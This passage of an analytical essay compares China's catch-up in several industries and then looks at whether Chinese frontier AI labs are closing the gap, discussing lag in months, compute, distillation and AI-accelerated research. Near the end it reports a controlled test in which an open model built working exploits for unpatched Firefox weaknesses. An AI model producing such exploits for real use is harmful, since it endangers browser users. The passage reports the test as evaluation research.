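The political scientist Zheng Yongnian and his colleagues proposed that China might fall into a "middle-technology trap". In *Amid US tech war, is China stuck in a middle-technology trap?*, Nurmamat describes how a developing country first benefits from low costs and industries moving in from richer countries. Later, its costs rise and its firms struggle to master the core technologies that the rich countries have kept. The Chinese Academy of Sciences has similarly warned that latecomers often get stuck because they import and imitate technology but make few original advances.

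This account fits medicines better than cycle time does in one respect. Chinese companies became good at improving drugs with known mechanisms before they discovered many new mechanisms of their own. A long cycle would predict a late start, but not that sequence.

A lack of original research is a weaker explanation for China's delay in jet engines, where the difficulty is making good blades consistently and learning how they wear. More original research might produce a better alloy, but it would not replace years of testing. The lasting usefulness of old knowledge, which is central to Lee's theory, explains more of the delay.

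The trap is also a claim about a whole country, so it cannot explain differences between industries unless some industries need more original research than others. In any case, China's problem may not be a shortage of science. *Whole-of-Nation Innovation* (2024), by the research centres IGCC in California and MERICS in Berlin, concludes that China has trouble turning scientific results into technology, and describes barriers between universities and business. It finds the government much better at directing industrial development.

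### Time and money

China may simply succeed where it spends enough for long enough. *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels* (2025), published by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, attributes China's recovery from earlier failures to planning, massive state funding and a willingness to adapt policies.

Shipbuilding supports this. China's world market share rose from 10% in 2005 to 50% in 2015, according to the talk *Economist Loren Brandt on China's Industrial Policy*. The government gave the industry about 550 billion yuan in subsidies between 2006 and 2013, including 330 billion that helped new shipyards enter. Shipbuilding is a mature industry, so rapid obsolescence is unlikely to explain such a quick rise.

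But the subsidies' effect on market share is clearer than their effect on technological catch-up. A study that Brandt cites found that much of the money went to inefficient shipyards and created excess capacity without raising the industry's profits much in the long run. Brandt also estimates that productivity growth in Chinese manufacturing fell from 5.1% a year in 2001–2004 to 1.1% in 2010–2013, while industrial policy was expanding. The financial crisis and the fading benefits of joining the World Trade Organization probably contributed to this fall.

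The short technology cycle of telecom equipment explains Huawei's fast early progress better than money does, since the company started with only a handful of researchers. The rural market also mattered.

Extra money also seems to help less in some industries than in others. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reviewed Made in China 2025, a government plan to upgrade ten industries, and found that China missed its goals in markets dominated by a few strong foreign companies. High initial investment was another obstacle. State funding should help most with this obstacle, so its limited effect suggests that the money was badly spent, was still too little, or couldn't buy the necessary experience.

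How well the government coordinates its spending may matter as much as the amount. In *When China's Industrial Policy Works — and When It Doesn't*, Chen and Tang (2025) attribute successes and failures to policy coordination. High-speed rail is a good example, since a single ministry controlled both the trains and the track. But to test this explanation, researchers would need to measure coordination before they knew whether a policy had succeeded.

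### Too few cases, chosen for their outcomes

All of these explanations face the same statistical problem. Among the seven clear cases, two have rounds of learning of ten years or more, and both lag. If a feature had no influence at all and picked two of the seven at random, both would be laggards one time in seven (3/7 × 2/6). The table has six features besides foreign limits. With six unrelated features to try, at least one would do this well about 60% of the time:

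1 − (6/7)^6 ≈ 0.60

The real features are related to each other and split the cases in different ways, so this is only a rough guide. But it shows that finding one feature that sorts most of the cases is weak evidence that the feature matters.

Combinations of features are even harder to test. Six features that can each be high or low produce 64 combinations, and ten cases can cover at most ten of them. Nobody knows, for example, how China would do with a simple product that took ten years to test, had no low-end market and required equipment that was not for sale.

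Much of the research also starts from successes. Lee says he compared Samsung, Hyundai and Huawei with their rivals because each had already overtaken its rival in sales. He argues that completed overtaking is so rare that these cases can be treated as the whole population and can show what overtaking requires. But there are other cases, such as Embraer overtaking Bombardier.

A single success without some factor shows that the factor is unnecessary, but successes alone cannot show that a factor helps. For instance, all three latecomers cited their rivals' patents less as they caught up, but latecomers that failed may have done the same. Finding out requires studying failures as well, including firms that disappeared before anyone wrote about them.

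Researchers may also disagree about what counts as a success. USCC includes biopharmaceuticals among China's successes under Made in China 2025, while Rhodium Group lists biomedicine drugs among the products for which China still depends heavily on foreign companies. Both can be right, because a country can develop several excellent drugs while importing many others. But whether medicines count for or against a theory depends on which judgement a researcher uses.

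A larger sample chosen without regard to outcomes would help. *Technological catch-up*, a study of 22 Chinese manufacturing industries, measures innovative ability from American patents granted between 1983 and 2017, adjusted for quality. Researchers could combine such data with each industry's early cycle time, the length of its rounds of learning and the size of its low-end market, though they would still need separate evidence on tacit knowledge. Twenty-two industries are still few for separating the effects of six features, but the sample would include industries whose results were too ordinary to attract a case study.

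## Which kind of technology frontier AI resembles

Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, is in one way a fairer test than the earlier cases, because nobody yet knows how it will turn out. American companies lead, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu follow. The explanations lead to different predictions. Models go out of date within months and each round of learning is short, which should favour China. But the work is extremely expensive, each advance builds on earlier ones, and the United States restricts sales of the best chips, much as in the industries where China lags.

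### Five layers that age at different speeds

Developers of a frontier model start with algorithms, meaning the model's design and the procedures for training it. In pretraining, thousands of chips in a data centre adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, until it predicts text well. Next comes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training makes whatever led to success more likely. Throughout, engineers decide which data to use, which settings to try and when to abandon a run, and they learn much of this only by doing it.

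A latecomer has to acquire each of these layers separately. The second column of the table is a judgement.

| Layer | How quickly it dates | How a latecomer can get it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Details within a year or two, the basic design much more slowly | Papers, published code, hiring | Learning which ideas work at large scale |
| Trained models | Within months | Downloads, or training on a rival's outputs | Companies keep their best models private |
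| Training know-how | Slowly | Hiring and practice | Expensive experiments |
| Data centres | Over several years | Building or renting | Enough chips to fill them |
| Chips | New designs every year or two, manufacturing skills much more slowly | Buying or making | Export controls and the lack of EUV machines |

In AI, the newest layer of the technology changes fastest. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most large language models, in 2017, and developers have since replaced their models many times but kept the transformer. Chipmakers likewise made many generations of chips with the same kind of lithography machine.

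Citation data are not yet enough to place AI on Lee's scale. Nobody seems to have published a relative cycle time for frontier AI that corrects for the field's growth, and the correction would be large. If the number of papers doubled every two years and researchers found everything from the past 20 years equally useful, the average citation would still be only about 3.4 years old. AI companies also publish some methods without patenting them and keep others secret, so even a corrected figure would be weak evidence about training know-how.

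Large training runs resemble complex product systems in that they are costly, a company carries out few of them, and choices about data, design and settings affect one another. But they produce software, so developers can try an idea on a small model first, much as Huawei began with small switches, and can copy a finished model at almost no cost. They also find most faults within weeks, whereas jet engine makers may wait a decade.

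### Why AI looks like a short-cycle technology

A lead in AI models loses value quickly because other companies can often reproduce an advance once they know it is possible. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. Several other companies had their own reasoning models within months, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by the research organisation Epoch AI. Some used several times less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that China's DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1.

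The same essay describes how a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, even though little information about it was public. With jet engines, by contrast, knowing that single-crystal blades work has not enabled anyone to cast them within a few months.

Many companies also release their models' weights for anyone to download, so a latecomer can study a recent model and build on it without first mastering ten years of earlier ones. Open-weight models were far behind closed ones in 2023, when Meta's Llama-2-70B scored 39.9 on a composite measure from the research firm SemiAnalysis and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. In December 2024, the open-weight DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1, compared with 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had come out seven months earlier.

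AI has a low-end market too. Moonshot charges half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* predicts that businesses will increasingly use open models for repetitive tasks. A company that only wants to sort invoices may be satisfied with last year's abilities at a low price, just as small Chinese towns were once satisfied with old-fashioned telephone switches.

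These features resemble those of telecom equipment and solar panels, so Lee's theory would predict fast catch-up. Reasoning models even look like a technology window. They gave latecomers an opening, but OpenAI introduced them itself and continued to benefit from them, as Canon and Nikon did with digital cameras, so the incumbent's experience kept some of its value.

### How many months behind

The best Chinese open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated this gap from the date a closed model first matched the open model's score on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

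The figure depends heavily on the day of measurement. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day for every day without a stronger open model. Moonshot had been selling access since 23 October, when the lag was only about 52 days. Other major open models were 71 to 175 days behind when they came out, including DeepSeek-R1 at 130. Raschka points out that American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the lag longer.

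The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, had found a lag of four to seven months for slightly older Chinese models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The two organisations use different tests, so Epoch AI's higher figure does not show that the lag grew again.

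The choice of test also matters in other comparisons. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions or accidentally include them in its training data, so the private benchmarks are probably the better guide. An estimate of three months therefore probably understates how far China lags in ordinary use.

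Open models are also only a rough proxy for Chinese ones. China leads among open models, where the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind in December. But a Chinese company could keep a stronger model private, and Alibaba has shown signs of starting to do so.

### Ten times the compute

Chinese companies are much further behind in compute than in model scores. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies Zhipu and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of about seven to one. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio at nine to one.

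In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres. They estimated its electricity capacity from the number and size of its cooling units, then worked out how many Huawei chips it could hold. They put its computing power at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

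The gap may grow if China has to depend on its own chips. Huawei's main AI chip has about three-quarters of the performance of an H100, while Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 have about two and a half times that of an H100. Huawei also makes fewer chips. Nvidia produces roughly 25 times as much compute as Huawei, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Nvidia sells to the whole world and Huawei is not China's only chipmaker, so 25 is not the ratio between the United States and China. But it is far above their ratio for chips already installed. Huawei cannot easily expand production without better lithography machines.

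Compute affects how fast a company learns, as well as how large a model it can train. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments. Some methods, including the transformer, save little compute in small models but a great deal in large ones, so a company with few chips may never discover how good they are. Companies with plenty of compute introduced most of the biggest innovations, including modern language models and reasoning models. Epoch AI acknowledges that scarcity can encourage efficiency, and DeepSeek developed influential methods for reinforcement learning and for reducing memory use.

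MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. If published papers contained everything the two companies needed, they could presumably skip many of these experiments. Some of the experiments may test original ideas, but the rest suggest that the companies are relearning things the leaders already know and have not published.

Know-how can move with people, as it did when Huawei hired engineers. The leading AI labs have an advantage in attracting researchers, because junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

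Good data may be harder to copy than good algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with different combinations of public methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, compared with 3.7 times for better model design. These collections were available to anyone, but if data matters as much in large models, a latecomer that reads every paper on model design will still lack much of what makes a private frontier model good.

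Customers provide another kind of data. Interconnects argues that companies with closed models might pull ahead by training directly on user feedback, much as ASML learned from chipmakers.

### What distillation can and cannot replace

Chinese companies can make up for some of the missing compute through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. Distillation is AI's closest equivalent to the production lines that Chinese solar companies bought, because both give a newcomer the results of other people's experiments without the need to repeat them. However, American AI companies want to stop distillation, whereas the sale of production lines was what solar equipment makers wanted.

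Transferring abilities from one AI model to another does not take much data. A few billion tokens (words or pieces of words) were enough to give smaller models many of DeepSeek-R1's abilities, and MiniMax may have obtained as many as 100 billion tokens from Claude.

However, distillation preserves easy abilities better than difficult ones. DeepSeek distilled R1, which has 37 billion active parameters, into a model with 1.5 billion. The small model scored 83.9% on a set of mathematics problems called MATH, where R1 scored 97.3%. On AIME, a harder competition, the small model scored 28.9% and R1 scored 79.8%. A latecomer that tested its model only on MATH would greatly overestimate how much it had copied.

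Epoch AI guesses, on weak evidence, that distillation narrows the tenfold compute gap several times over but does not close it. The effect depends on whether the leader benefits as well:

effective gap = compute gap × leader's efficiency gain / follower's efficiency gain

If only the follower can use an idea that makes it four times as efficient, a tenfold gap shrinks to 2.5. If the leader can use the same idea to double its own efficiency, the gap shrinks to 5, and if both gain fourfold, it stays at 10. Leaders can read their rivals' papers and download their models, so published methods often help both sides. Distillation helps the follower more, since the leader has no stronger model to learn from.

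The same arithmetic shows why chip supply matters. If the compute gap grew to 25 times, which is the ratio of Nvidia's output to Huawei's, a fourfold gain for the follower would still leave a gap of 6.25 times.

Distillation also depends on access. If a company keeps its strongest model private or sells it only to selected customers, the follower has to learn from an older one. Even with full access, the follower probably has to run its own large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own mistakes rather than a teacher's answers.

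### Why three months can be a larger gap than before

A constant lag in months means a constant gap in ability only if the frontier advances at a constant pace. If the leaders start to improve twice as fast, a follower that stays three months behind will end up twice as far behind in ability.

One measure of this pace is a model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, originally found that time horizons doubled about every seven months. For more recent models, the doubling time is about 3.5 months, according to *METR Time Horizons*. A model three months ahead of its rival could handle tasks 35% longer at the old pace (2^(3/7) ≈ 1.35) and 81% longer at the new one (2^(3/3.5) ≈ 1.81).

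A more dramatic acceleration appears in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist released the figures in November 2026 (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to them for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate it falls by 0.039 in three months, which would have taken about 21 months at the old rate:

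0.156 × 3/12 = 0.039, and 0.039 / 0.022 ≈ 1.8 years

A three-month lag for a Chinese company today is not equivalent to a 21-month lag in 2024. The old rate of improvement is a very low baseline, because OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The company's models became much better in that time through reinforcement learning and reasoning, which pretraining loss does not capture. For example, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149.

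The recent rate may also be temporary. In *gw's Shortform*, on the discussion site LessWrong, gw (2026) suggested that OpenAI had struggled with pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied the research it had accumulated in that time all at once. If so, part of the fast fall was delayed from earlier, and the fall should slow when the backlog runs out.

The data also have problems. They cover only 13 models, few of them from after the break, and OpenAI tested them on a small sample of its own code. The company also changed how its models divide text into tokens, and the figures may not fully correct for that. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

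Two broad capability indices do not show the same break. On one of them, Epoch AI first put open models three months and about 7 points behind the leaders, then four months and 8 points behind in the first months of 2026. By that measure, the gap hardly changed. On 5 December, METR researchers proposed as a hypothesis that models differ in how well they use long outputs, which might explain the disagreement (Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026)).

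Finally, the loss figures cover only one American company. Chinese pretraining may have sped up too, but outsiders cannot check because, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, companies rarely publish such data. The time horizons are therefore better evidence that three months now represents more progress than it used to, and they imply a much smaller change than a factor of seven.

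### AI that helps to build its successor

AI differs from every earlier case, including jet engines, because it can do some of the research for its own next generation. If AI speeds up AI research, cumulativeness becomes much stronger, and the company with the best model also has the best tool for developing the next one.

Estimates differ on how much AI already speeds up AI research. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the gains were perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thought in November that AI labour had already roughly doubled the speed of progress. He also attributed part of the recent acceleration to reinforcement learning, which had made progress easier.

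The effect could soon be larger. According to Lorica, OpenAI's chief scientist thinks AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

The compute needed for experiments may limit this speed-up. An agent that finishes a four-hour task saves a researcher an afternoon, but the project may still have to wait three weeks for a training run. Davidson argues that compute has not limited the speed-up so far, but he thinks it quite possible that it will later.

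A leader that speeds up can widen its lead in ability without widening it in months. Suppose models above a certain level double the pace of research, and the follower reaches this level three months after the leader. In those three months, the leader makes progress that would have taken six months at the old pace. The follower then speeds up too and makes the same progress in three months. It is still three months behind, but the gap in ability has doubled.

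This assumes that the follower can run as many AI researchers as the leader. With a tenth of the compute it probably can't, and its lag would then grow in months as well. Epoch AI gives this as a reason the gap in ability could widen even if the compute gap stayed the same.

### Keeping pace, overtaking or falling behind

Those who expect Chinese companies to keep pace can point out that their lag has stayed within a fairly narrow range for two years. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, writing at Interconnects, describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much over the following two or three years, but it was less sure about the longer term, when China might make enough good chips of its own.

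Optimism about overtaking tends to follow strong releases. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Shen (2026) reported in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts thought it could narrow the gap to weeks. In *Prediction*, Dborin extended a trend line on one popular index and projected that open models would draw level on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka used a related index and put the best open model 93 days behind. Dborin had also examined the average gap across 18 benchmarks, which had stayed flat at just under five months and turned out to be the better guide.

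A stronger argument for overtaking is that a new method might matter more than compute. A Chinese company could discover the next advance comparable to reasoning models, and its rivals would need some months to copy it. But those rivals would have far more chips, so the Chinese company would have to keep making such discoveries to stay ahead.

The case that China will fall behind became stronger in November 2026. Parekh (2026) describes in *AI* how the US government and AI companies moved simultaneously against three resources that Chinese companies had used to train models: smuggled Nvidia chips, chips rented abroad and the outputs of American models. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. Earlier in the year, Tang Jie, a leading figure at Zhipu, had suggested that the gap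 might already be widening.

A nine-month lead would not be a collapse, since the writer Dan Wang already put the American lead at six to nine months that November, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. American companies might also slow down on purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed limits they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. Parrack argues that the United States could slow down without losing its main advantage, which is its compute rather than a few months of research. A follower would catch up more easily during a pause, but it would still have fewer chips when the pause ended.

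Chinese companies seem most likely to keep pace over the next year or two, with a somewhat longer lag if the new restrictions work. To overtake their rivals, they would have to be much more inventive than those rivals or get far more compute than expected.

### Whether the frontier matters most

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding would question how much this matters. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argued that countries gain most from a general-purpose technology, one that is useful across many industries, by spreading it widely rather than by inventing it first. Germany led in advanced fields such as synthetic dyes in the late nineteenth century, but the United States trained large numbers of mechanical engineers, used new machine tools throughout its manufacturing, and became the leading industrial power.

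On this view, a three-month lag is unimportant if Chinese hospitals and factories put AI to better use. Cheap open models should help them, as most office work doesn't require the world's best model. But Ding argued in a 2023 article on the "diffusion deficit" that China was better at producing new technology than at spreading it through its economy. China's rapid adoption of solar panels and electric cars is some evidence against this, though a hospital may need years to reorganise its work around AI, far longer than a driver needs to switch to an electric car.

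Chip shortages also limit diffusion, because every use of a model takes compute. A country with a seventh of its rival's compute can run far fewer AI workers, even with equally good models. Ding's argument therefore reduces the importance of the lag in months more than that of chips.

Being at the frontier matters most where being first is decisive. Bogaart and colleagues report a controlled test in which researchers at Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 attack six versions of the Firefox web browser. The model identified weaknesses from security fixes that had not yet reached users, then built working attacks for about $1,000 per version. GLM-5.3 is an open model several months behind the leaders, but it was good enough to be dangerous. Defenders with a better model might have found and repaired the same weaknesses months earlier, so a short lead can be valuable even if it never grows.

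### Following closely and leading

Which earlier technology AI resembles depends on whether a company is following or leading. A follower can use published methods, downloaded weights and a rival's outputs, and it can sell a cheaper model to customers who don't need the best. In these respects AI is like solar panels and telecom equipment. A leader has to run many large experiments to find out what works before anyone else has shown it. In this respect AI is more like memory chips, where each generation was short-lived but Samsung stayed ahead for decades because it could pay for the next one.

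Huawei moved from following to leading, so following can prepare a company to lead. But Huawei could buy most of the foreign chips it needed while it was learning. Distillation also becomes less useful as a follower catches up, and a company at the frontier has no better model to copy.

The restrictions of November 2026 should help show what has kept Chinese companies so close. If they relied mainly on published methods and their own skill, their lag on private benchmarks should still be under a year at the end of 2027. If they relied on American chips and the outputs of American models, the lag should be clearly longer by then, provided that the restrictions are enforced. Leadership would require stronger evidence than a short lag, such as a Chinese company staying at the top of an index for six months, or introducing a method that OpenAI and Anthropic then had to copy in order to compete.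 A week at the top could be due to the timing of releases.
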